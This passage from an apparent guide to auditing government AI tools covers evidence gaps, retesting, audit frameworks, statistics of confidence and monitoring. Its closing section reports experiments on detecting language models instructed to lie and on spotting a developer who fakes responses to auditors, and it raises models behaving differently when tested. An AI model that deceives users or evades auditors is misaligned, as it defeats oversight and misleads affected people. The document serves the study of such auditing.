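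An assessor can find exclusions more easily with a record that the tool does not produce. Zhao separates the integrity of a log from its completeness. Signatures can show that someone altered an entry, but not that an event went unrecorded. In the example, the mailroom counted 2,200 letters that week, but the results file has 2,000. The missing 200 were handwritten letters that the scanner could not read well.

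To meet the 90% accuracy target across all 2,200 letters, the tool would have to sort at least 140 of the 200 handwritten letters correctly. If it got only half of them right, overall accuracy would be 88%. The department may have good reasons to send handwritten letters straight to staff, but then the claim should apply only to typed letters. If the tool also sorts handwritten letters in daily use, leaving them out of the test is a serious fault.

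The sample may also contain a different mix of letters from ordinary mail. Among Yorke's parliamentary questions, one topic made up 17.4% and several made up under 1% each. She took 60 questions from most topics, including rare ones, and used weights to restore the real proportions when she estimated topic shares. A department might sensibly collect extra urgent letters to measure false negatives, but it would then need to apply similar weights when it estimates overall accuracy.

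Finally, the assessor should ask how the team learned which claimants were disabled. If it matched letters to benefit records, it could not assign letters without a reference number to either group. Those letters would be missing from both false negative rates, and people in a crisis may be more likely to leave the number out.

### Repeat some tests and add new ones

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) advises buyers of AI to "ask for records, not descriptions". It suggests requesting a sample of real outputs, having an independent verifier check them, and asking the supplier to restore the evidence for an output from before the last update. Most audits happen after an update, so a system that fails this last test cannot support a later review. For the letter sorter, the assessor could choose one letter from early March and ask for the version, instructions and score that determined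 its label.

Even careful researchers lose such records. Yorke tested 17 configurations, but her raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment storing them was deleted. Labels and scores survived for eight of the configurations.

The assessor can then re-perform parts of the evaluation. Recalculating the 92% from the results file tests the department's arithmetic. Asking an independent caseworker to label 200 of the letters, without seeing earlier answers, tests the reference labels. Running the tool again on the same letters tests whether the reported outputs came from it. *Who Audits Whom* calls for repeating checks on separate systems, so that a fault in the department's setup does not also affect the assessor's result, and treats any divergence as a finding. For a generative system, the assessor must allow for some variation between runs. Two unchanged runs in Yorke's experiment differed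 on 2.78% of labels on average, so the assessor should decide beforehand how many differences would be too many.

Agreement between AI systems cannot replace the human labels. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's configurations assigned the same topic, but the human coders had assigned a different one. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but an assessor could not tell which by checking whether a second model agreed.

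If the monthly updates retrain the model on recent mail, version 3.4 may already have learned from the March letters and their labels. The assessor would do better to test it on new letters collected from May.

New tests can also cover questions the department did not ask. Boban recommends making small changes that should not affect the answer. For letters, these could be spelling mistakes or a different font. Riksrevisjonen describes a counterfactual test, in which the assessor changes only one characteristic. The assessor might add a mention of a wheelchair to an eviction letter and see whether the label changes. This is difficult to do well because characteristics are correlated, so a disabled claimant's letter may also mention different benefits and use different words. Removing disability from the model's inputs would not rule out unequal treatment, since the model can infer it from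 the rest of the letter.

An assessor can also compare the system with a trivial baseline, which Zhao asks for when someone claims that an evaluation proves an agent's ability. If a search for words such as "eviction" and "food bank" also sorts 91% of letters correctly, the department has little reason to run a model that is harder to check.

### Interview staff and check change control

Interviews show whether the documents describe what people do. A caseworker can say what happens when an eviction letter turns up in the routine pile, and whether anyone records the mistake. If nobody does, the department's low number of incident reports is very weak evidence that mistakes are rare. The assessor should ask the supplier, the manager and the caseworkers the same question separately, and look for a record that supports their answers.

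Riksrevisjonen's questions about change control include how a body evaluates the consequences of a change and who authorises it. If a supplier manages the system, the auditors also ask for agreements on logging, updates, backups and access. The assessor could trace both of the department's recent updates from the first request to release, comparing the dates of the tests, the approval and the release. An approval dated two days after the release would show that the control failed, regardless of the test results.

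*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests looking for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or materially altered a decision. An assessor can similarly check whether a failed test has ever delayed a monthly update. If none has, either the updates have been very good or nobody acts on the tests.

### Decide what to do about missing items

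Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated exception contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, even when other records are missing. To support the claim, the evidence must show that the records capture every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the audit identifies the missing record.

The reason for a gap in the evidence affects the verdict. Suppose the department says a manager approved every update before release, but the assessor finds no approval for the April update. If the approvals register is complete for the period, the missing entry contradicts the claim. If the department lost part of the register when it moved to new software, the assessor cannot tell whether a manager approved the update.

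Before reporting a gap, the assessor should look for other evidence. If the results for each letter are missing, the assessor could rerun the test, provided the department archived version 3.2. If it did not, a new test can cover version 3.4 but cannot confirm the March figure. If the supplier refuses to disclose its training data, the assessor cannot check them for overlap with the test letters, but any letters written after training ended could not have been in those data.

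Some gaps will remain, and the assessor should not fill them with favourable assumptions. *Who Audits Whom* caps its independence grade when a developer withholds details of the systems involved, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". INTOSAI's qualified opinions and disclaimers serve the same purpose for the audit as a whole.

### Write a conclusion with its limits

AI tools can help an assessor to gather evidence, but *Who Audits Whom* reserves the opinion for a named person who has authority to withhold it. On the letter sorter, that person might write:

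> In our opinion, the department correctly reported that version 3.2 agreed with its caseworkers on 92% of typed letters received in the week of 2 March. Version 3.4, now in service, achieved a similar rate on 500 typed letters from May. In the March test, the difference in missed urgent letters between disabled and other claimants exceeded the department's limit. We give no opinion on handwritten letters, for which we saw no test results, or on versions released after 3.4.

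This opinion confirms a number but does not approve the tool. A minister could not properly cite it as proof that the system is fair or that it works on all the mail. Zhao's verdicts would not be enough on their own, because they leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, which a professional conclusion must account for.

### The audit offices' catalogue and helper tool

Public auditors can take some of these questions from existing guidance. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper and audit catalogue on 24 November 2020 and updated them in 2023. They wrote for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the German office, says the five offices drew on audits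 of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of AI and scientific findings. They had few live systems to learn from. NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, written soon afterwards, says the UK office was not finding many uses of machine learning in decisions.

The catalogue suggests audit topics according to risk and gives methods for testing them. Its accompanying spreadsheet, the helper tool, lets auditors build a questionnaire for a particular audit. The NAO presents the current edition as the work of the same five offices and Brazil's. This edition is also for audited bodies, which can see which controls auditors expect at each stage, collect the evidence as they go and avoid surprises. The department in the example could have learned from it that an auditor would look into change control, and prepared its approval records before May.

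*The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*, a 2023–24 audit report by Riksrevisjonen, shows how an office can turn the catalogue into an assessment. The auditors combined questions from the catalogue with others from a Dutch framework that also covers simpler algorithms. They grouped the questions under privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security, with a further group for governance. They scored each requirement 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and gave the total for each principle as a percentage.

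The percentages make systems easy to compare but can hide a serious failure. A system rated high on nine requirements and low on one scores 90%, even if the low rating is for testing the model on its training data. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" and accepts that a low or medium rating may be enough where a requirement matters less to a given system. The score therefore describes how much a body has done, and someone would still have to judge which gaps matter before reaching an assurance conclusion.

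### The Carnegie Mellon framework and its trials

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a fuller procedure for outside assessors, with four instruments. A responsibility matrix sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should do at each stage of a project. An interview protocol lists questions for each role. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The fourth instrument is a template for the report.

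The assessor first identifies people in each role, then interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor uses the maturity matrix to grade both the team's process and its outcome. On organisational feasibility, for example, the process is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing method is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

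The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest, "inadequate access", means that an assessor who saw too little doesn't have to judge the system. The second is for systems that fail baseline expectations, the third for systems that meet them, and the fourth for systems that also follow best practice.

The team tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool that tagged business documents for later processing at a large private firm, which had already decommissioned it. The team interviewed four employees. One said that leaders had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Another described "building something that no one was asking for".

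The second system, still in testing, was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three users. One user wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and the user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Any review that relies on interviews several years into a project may face the same problem.

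The researchers also interviewed six experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked about the experts' backgrounds and current practice, presented the framework for ten minutes and then asked for opinions on it. Most considered it sound and usable, though one found it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some expected inconsistencies between assessors and thought the resulting errors could be severe. A lawyer at an automotive company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Three experts had worked in financial services, two were at automotive companies and one was at a non-profit, but none came from a national audit office.

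The pilots show that the interviews can bring problems to light, but not that the grades are right. The researchers did not collect the data, the recorded model performance or the documentation in either pilot, so the half of the method used to judge outcomes is largely untested. Under the framework's own scale, an assessor who has only interviews would probably have to stop at the lowest grade.

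The researchers also ran both pilots themselves and revised the instruments as they went. This is reasonable for a prototype, but it means nobody independent has tested the final version. No second team graded the same system, no control group used another method, and nobody checked later whether either organisation had improved. The researchers did not interview people who needed housing. They describe their evidence as exploratory and call for long-term studies. Part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance.

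### When another body can reuse the evidence

A second department might want to use the same letter sorter and ask to rely on the first department's tests. According to Zhao, an evaluation record cannot by itself establish that its results transfer to a new deployment. The second department has to show that its version, configuration, population of letters, use and threshold match the first department's.

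The effect of a change in population is easy to underestimate. In the first department, 20% of letters were urgent. The tool marked 512 letters as urgent, and 376 of them (73%) were. If only 5% of the second department's letters were urgent and the tool made errors at the same rates on urgent and routine letters, its accuracy would be almost unchanged, at just under 92%. But it would mark about 256 of every 2,000 letters as urgent, and only 94 of those (37%) would be. Staff who find that most letters marked urgent are routine may stop reading the marked letters first. In practice, the error rates would probably change too, because the letters would concern different subjects.

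The threshold is the score that determines which pile the tool sends a letter to, and a threshold set for one configuration may not suit another. Yorke applied a hypothetical rule to all eight of her configurations, under which any answer scoring below 0.99 would be referred to a person. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. This may be partly because some configurations wrote out their reasoning first, so the extracted score could come from a point before the final answer. A department that copied the 0.99 threshold without checking what the score measured could refer almost none of its letters to staff, or about two-fifths of them.

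Evidence gathered for one use may not support another, even if the software and letters are identical. The first department tested whether the tool could set a reading order. If the second department lets it close routine letters without a reply, each missed urgent letter does far more harm, so a 5% false negative rate that was tolerable before may no longer be acceptable.

The second department can still save a lot of work. Records of the supplier's update process apply to both departments if they receive the same releases. It can copy and adapt the labelling instructions and test scripts, and security results may carry over if the software runs in the same setup. The second department should label a few hundred of its own letters and test the tool on those. It should also ask for the first department's failures and exclusions, because that test left out 200 handwritten letters, and any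 assurance based on it would not cover them.

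## What statistics allow an auditor to conclude

A few hundred labelled letters can settle some questions about an AI tool but are far too few for others. Before anyone labels a letter, an auditor can work out which questions a sample can settle from its size and the claim it has to support.

### A passing sample and a passing tool

The UK testing framework, as quoted by Yorke, gives an illustrative pass mark of more than 80% acceptable outputs. Suppose a department has a tool that drafts replies to claimants' letters, and reviewers accept 42 of 50 drafts, or 84%. The sample passes, but the tool might not pass on all the drafts it will write for similar letters, because another 50 drafts could have scored differently.

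A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the tool's true rate. If auditors used the method on many tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. One version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where n is the number of outputs. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate.

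To check whether 80% belongs in the interval, the auditor sets p to 0.8 and n to 50. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 11.1 points. The observed 84% is only 4 points above 80%, so 80% is in the interval, which runs from 71.5% to 91.7%. A tool that satisfied reviewers 72% of the time could plausibly have produced this result.

If reviewers accept 420 drafts out of 500, the score is still 84%, but the margin around 80% shrinks to 3.5 points. The interval now runs from 80.5% to 87.0%, so the department can claim a pass, though 417 acceptable drafts would not have been enough. With only 50 drafts, the department would have needed 46 acceptable ones to pass.

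Boban's formula gives the level of confidence that performance meets a threshold. For a threshold of 80%, the level is about 69% if a tool scores 42 out of 50 and about 99% if it scores 420 out of 500. Both scores are 84%, so a department that reports only the percentage leaves out the sample size, which an auditor needs to calculate the confidence level.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, which calculates the standard error from the observed score and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for tests of language models. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that it is unreliable below a few hundred cases. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. At 100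 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Wilson intervals did better, and so did Bayesian ones, which start from an assumption about plausible rates and update it with the results. For 42 out of 50, the simple formula gives 74% to 94%, and both limits are slightly too high. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works with thousands of cases, so the dispute matters mainly for the small, expensive tests that departments are likely to run on specialist work.

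*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy need a wider interval because a different selection of questions could have been easier or harder. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for an auditor who only confirms that the department reported its test score correctly, but an auditor drawing conclusions about the replies claimants will receive needs generalised accuracy.

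### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the department wants to know how often the drafting tool gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline. If the tool does so in a share p of drafts, the chance that n independent drafts all give the right deadline is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of finding no wrong deadlines. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

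| Clean drafts | Failure rate the test can rule out, at 95% confidence | Failures this could still mean in 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above 5.8% | About 5,800 |
| 300 | Above 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | About 10 |

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the department would need about 4,700 drafts to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. If the team fixes the fault and restarts the count from zero, it needs new drafts, because it designed the fix around the old ones.

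With no failures, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. It is useless here because twenty clean drafts would appear to prove that the tool never makes the mistake.

The bound in the table also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong deadline. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 drafts supports the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

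### Differences between groups

The letter sorter missed 5% of urgent letters from claimants with no recorded disability and 9% from claimants with a recorded disability. To find the standard error of that four-point gap, the auditor squares the standard errors of the two rates, adds them and takes the square root. With 500 urgent letters in each group, this is √(0.05 × 0.95/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500), or 1.6 points, and the interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 7 points. With 100 in each group, the interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. This wider interval includes zero, so the sorter may treat the groups equally or miss a smaller share of urgent letters from disabled claimants.

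The invented department had 300 urgent letters from one group and 100 from the other, disabled claimants, which gives a range of about −2 to 10 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding letters from the larger one would barely help. The department found only 100 urgent letters from disabled claimants among 2,000 letters, so to find 500 it would have to label about 10,000 or find a way to pick out likely candidates.

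An interval that includes zero is not evidence of equal treatment, because this one also includes a gap of ten points. An interval of 1 to 7 points shows that some gap exists, but not that the sorter breaks the department's three-point limit. An auditor could conclude that the gap is within the limit only if the whole interval lay below three points. If the observed gap were two points, that would take about 5,000 urgent letters in each group.

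Samples of a realistic size are often too small for the department to show that it meets a fairness limit or for the auditor to show that it doesn't. The criterion should specify in advance whether the department must prove compliance or the auditor must prove a breach. Otherwise each side can claim that an inconclusive result supports its position.

A larger sample cannot settle which difference between groups an auditor should measure. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to a similar reoffending rate in each group. Researchers later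 ran an automated fairness checker on the data and found support for both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

### Variation between cases and between runs

A generative tool may draft a good reply to a letter on one run and a poor one on the next. Its average score is then uncertain for two reasons: some letters are harder than others, and the result for any one letter depends partly on luck. For n letters run K times each, Miller gives the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) as:

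(variance between letters + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Testing more letters reduces both the variance between letters and the variance between runs, while repeating runs on the same letters reduces only the variance between runs. In Miller's worked example, questions range evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under those assumptions, running the model on 100 letters an unlimited number of times would give the same precision as running it once on each of 300 different letters.

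If a classifier always gives the same letter the same label, running it again on the same letters adds no information about its accuracy. Ten runs of 100 letters produce 1,000 results but only 100 independent observations. A confidence interval calculated as if there were 1,000 would be about a third as wide as it should be.

Tasks with the same score can differ in how much of the variation comes from the choice of questions and how much from repeated runs of the same question. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. The reverse was true for formal logic problems. An auditor would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task and more from extra runs on the logic task.

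A model's temperature setting controls how random its outputs are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove variation between runs, unless the purpose is to study the model at the lower setting. In one of his hypothetical examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions, and in another it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. An auditor who can see the model's probability for each possible answer can sometimes eliminate the variation between runs without changing the temperature.

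Related cases cause much the same problem as repeated ones. If a charity helps 40 claimants write to the department using one template, a tool that misreads the template will probably get all 40 letters wrong. Miller measured the effect on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted formula gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when samples were small.

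Auditors often need to compare versions of a system, such as versions 3.2 and 3.4 of the letter sorter. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that a two-point difference in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. If both versions sort the same letters and the auditor has the results for each letter, analysing the differences letter by letter makes the comparison more precise. A hard letter is usually hard for both versions, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

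### When there are many comparisons

If an auditor checks 20 groups for unfair treatment, each at the usual 5% level, and the checks are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system treats everyone equally. Yorke compared the accuracy of eight configurations, which makes 28 pairs, and applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

The Holm method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/28, the next smallest to be below 0.05/27, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. None of Yorke's differences in accuracy was statistically significant after correction.

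Corrections also make real unfairness harder to detect. Suppose the four-point gap, with 500 urgent letters in each group, is one of 20 comparisons. Its interval is about 1 to 7 points before a simple correction and about −1 to 9 after it. The corrected interval includes zero, so the auditor can no longer conclude that there is a gap. A department could therefore hide an awkward result by adding unnecessary comparisons. It is better to name the few most important comparisons before the test and treat any other finding as a lead to check on new letters.

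Choosing the best of several versions makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the drafting tool, all with a true acceptance rate of 80%, and tests each on its own set of 50 drafts. Any one version has less than a 2% chance of getting 46 or more accepted, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 17%. An auditor who sees only the winner's result cannot correct for this, so the evidence package should record how many versions the team tried. Testing the winning version again on new drafts would solve the problem.

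### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

All of these calculations assume a random sample from the population that the claim covers. Suppose 10% of letters never reach the test, and the tool's acceptance rate on the others is 84%. Its rate across all letters could be anywhere from about 76% to 86%. Testing more of the others would not narrow that range, even if it made the result highly statistically significant. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems* calls for testers to document how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases. It also asks them to determine statistical significance while considering the limitations.

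Errors in the reference labels can raise or lower a score. If reviewers misjudge 5% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones, an observed acceptance rate of 84% corresponds to a true rate of about 88%. The distortion is worse for rare failures. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They would report a failure rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate.

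Sometimes no label is clearly right. One parliamentary question in Yorke's experiment concerned violence against women, a refuge in financial crisis and the risk of homelessness. The human coders labelled it law and crime. Five of the eight configurations chose the same label, and three chose social welfare. An accuracy score counts those three as errors, though a reasonable person could have made the same choice. With a second set of human labels, the auditor could see how often such cases arise.

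Even a perfect sample goes out of date as the inputs drift. If a new benefit starts in June, an interval calculated from March's letters does not apply to questions about that benefit.

### Whether an audit can certify a probabilistic model

There is a reasonable case that no audit can certify a probabilistic model, because an auditor can test only a tiny share of the inputs the model will receive. A US Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for test teams says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in input, and because some models are too complex and opaque to understand. The model may also change after the test, which is one reason CDDO says that evaluating AI "isn't about proving it works once".

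These points are right, but they rule out only an unconditional certificate, and auditors do not give those for anything else either. A financial auditor tests a sample of transactions and reports on a stated period. A conclusion about the drafting tool could have the same form:

> We are 95% confident that reviewers would accept at least 80% of the replies that version 2.1, in its March configuration, drafts to typed letters about housing. This conclusion expires on 30 September, or earlier if the version, the configuration or the mix of letters changes.

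*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026), a theoretical paper on probability in changing conditions, provides a more demanding checklist. A claim should state, among other things, the event it concerns, the rule for scoring it, the information used and what counts as a repetition of the same situation. It should also state which conditions must hold for it to remain valid. For the drafting tool, a repetition might be another typed housing letter from the same region, and a change in housing law might invalidate the claim. The department can watch for a change in the law, whereas an expiry date is only a guess about when something will change.

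Bounded claims work well for errors that are fairly common and individually tolerable, such as clumsy wording, but much less well for rare and severe harms. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000, the department would need about 300,000 clean cases, and reviewers would have to judge every one correctly. Testers can usually find severe failures more effectively by deliberately choosing difficult cases, but such a sample cannot show how often those failures will happen in ordinary use. The auditor would have to rely on other safeguards, such as a caseworker's chance to spot a dangerous draft before it reaches the claimant.

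A bounded claim needs a defined population of inputs. The letter sorter has one, but people can ask a public chatbot anything. Attackers also choose their questions deliberately, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary questions may occur every time once someone has found the right wording. For agents, small error rates can build up over many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one in a 50-step task. An auditor can test an agent on a defined list of tasks, but the results do not support a claim about other tasks.

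Some models change faster than anyone can test them. If the supplier updates the letter sorter every month and staff need six weeks to label 3,000 letters, the department will never have a current result. It can extend an old result a little by running both versions on the same letters, which requires no labelling by staff. If the versions agree on all 3,000 letters in a random sample, the update has probably changed fewer than 0.1% of labels, so the error rate cannot have risen by more than that. This doesn't help with a generative tool that words every reply differently, or with an update that changes many labels, so both need a new test.

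### Monitoring and its own errors

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as continuous monitoring. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that a system has broken a stated limit, and someone intervenes when the risk becomes too high. This suits a changing system better than a single test does, but each check can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

Suppose the letter sorter's normal error rate is 8%. Each month, staff check 200 random letters and raise an alert if they find 23 or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and a 46% chance of at least one in a year. If the error rate rises to 12%, the monthly check will miss the change almost four times out of ten. Checking 800 letters a month would catch it about 98% of the time with a similar rate of false alarms, but staff would have to read four times as many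 letters. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods designed for repeated decisions, some of which control the chance of a false alarm however often the auditor looks.

The department may also learn late, or never, whether a letter was really urgent. Caseworkers read the letters that the tool marks as urgent, so they soon notice a routine letter among them. An urgent letter in the routine pile may stay there unread. A monitor that relied on caseworkers' corrections would therefore miss these urgent letters, which are the more harmful errors. The department could have staff read a random sample of the routine pile, but the sample would need to be large. In the invented March test, 24 of the 1,488 letters in the routine pile were urgent, so a sample of 200 would contain about three, too few to tell whether the problem had grown by half.

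Alerts based on Boban's drift measures, such as a change in the share of cases flagged, need no labels, so they are quick and inexpensive. But they can go off for harmless reasons, such as a seasonal rise in letters about heating, and they can miss real failures. For example, if the letter sorter starts missing ten more urgent letters a week and marking ten more routine ones as urgent, the share it marks as urgent does not change.

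The monitoring system can also be wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that large audits need automated filters to select relevant records, and that these filters can introduce errors. If a second AI model judges the outputs, someone has to measure its error rate against human judgements and repeat the measurement when that model changes.

Even a correct alert may not lead to a quick repair. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that a live system often needs fixing too soon for full retraining, and Verma and colleagues warn that harm can spread before a problem found after deployment is fixed. The department should decide before launch what will happen when an alert goes off. For the letter sorter, staff could read all the mail themselves until someone finds the cause.

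## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A department can answer an auditor's queries without revealing anything about the model that produced the answers. Auditors often want more access, and suppliers often resist giving it. Several experiments published in 2026 measured what an auditor gains by seeing inside a model. Internal access helped a lot with some questions and hardly at all with others.

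### Varying access, queries and computing capacity

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources together: access, the number of queries, and computing capacity. A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of hidden layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The researchers started with access to the answer alone, then added the score behind it, and then the hidden layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input. They measured computing capacity by the size of a "probe", a small neural network that acted as the auditor.

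| Task for the probe | Models under audit | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a false response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

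For each combination of resources, the researchers trained a probe on cases with known answers, tested it on new cases and repeated this 64 times. They then drew curves joining the combinations that worked equally well. If a curve joins a combination with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. A better probe might do more with the same resources, so the method gives a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. But the curves use whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance.

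#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the claims model, it could be the difference between the shares of men and women whose claims it flags. The researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial dataset with five inputs, and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of gaps.

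More queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals by only 1 to 3. This is because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

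The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits, because the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, whereas an auditor can subtract one average from the other with almost no computing.

An auditor can also measure this kind of gap without knowing the correct answers. To calculate the letter sorter's false negative rates, however, someone has to decide which letters were really urgent, because no level of access to the model provides those labels.

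#### False responses

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input, as if an auditor submitted a self-employed claimant's file and the department returned the answer for someone else. The researchers made this hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that had the opposite answer and about the same degree of certainty. The probe had to classify each response as honest or dishonest.

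They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was. A "yes" for one claimant looks exactly like a "yes" for another, so the probe could detect the swap only by learning to predict the model's answers itself. On average, the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so the probe still ranked roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

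The cheating developer in this experiment substituted a different input but gave the auditor the model's real internal numbers for that input. A more determined developer might fake the internal numbers too. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers consistently would be harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test this.

If the department allows it, an auditor can also submit claims directly to the live system, which was not possible in the probe. Nobody then has the opportunity to swap the answers by hand.

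#### Lies

The third task used existing transcripts from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In each, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and reply but not the instruction.

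Most of the benefit of access to hidden layers came from one layer. The layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More queries only partly made up for lacking this access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

The benefit of full access differed considerably between models. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. An access requirement based on tests of Gemma would therefore be too lax for Mistral.

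The researchers then tried the probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie. In the first, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gave a different answer than it had in neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its established description of itself. With all the layers and all the transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the second kind, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

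A probe with hidden layers scored slightly lower on unfamiliar lies when it was trained on more transcripts. It had probably learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not appear in a model that lied for another reason.

### What these tasks show about a public service

The first two results should hold for larger systems because they depend on what outputs contain. Even if a department's model has hundreds of inputs instead of five, unequal flag rates will still be visible in its flags, and a bare flag won't reveal whose file produced it. The sizes of the gains probably won't carry over. The experiment didn't include the missing data and correlated characteristics found in real claims, or the possibility that an officer may treat two identical flags differently.

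Lie detection is less relevant to the usual problems of a public service. If a benefits chatbot gives last year's savings limit because its source page is out of date, it isn't lying in the experiment's sense, since it would give the same wrong answer under any instruction. An auditor would find that error by checking the answer against the regulations. A lie detector would be useful if the auditor suspected that a model behaved differently when tested. The auditor would not then know what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide to the detector's performance than 0.99.

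Goyal and colleagues describe their tasks as illustrative and leave model weights, training data, internal documents and logs for later work. Their method requires full access and known answers, so an auditor could not run it on a system that a supplier keeps closed. Researchers can still use it to inform rules on access.

### Other comparisons of access

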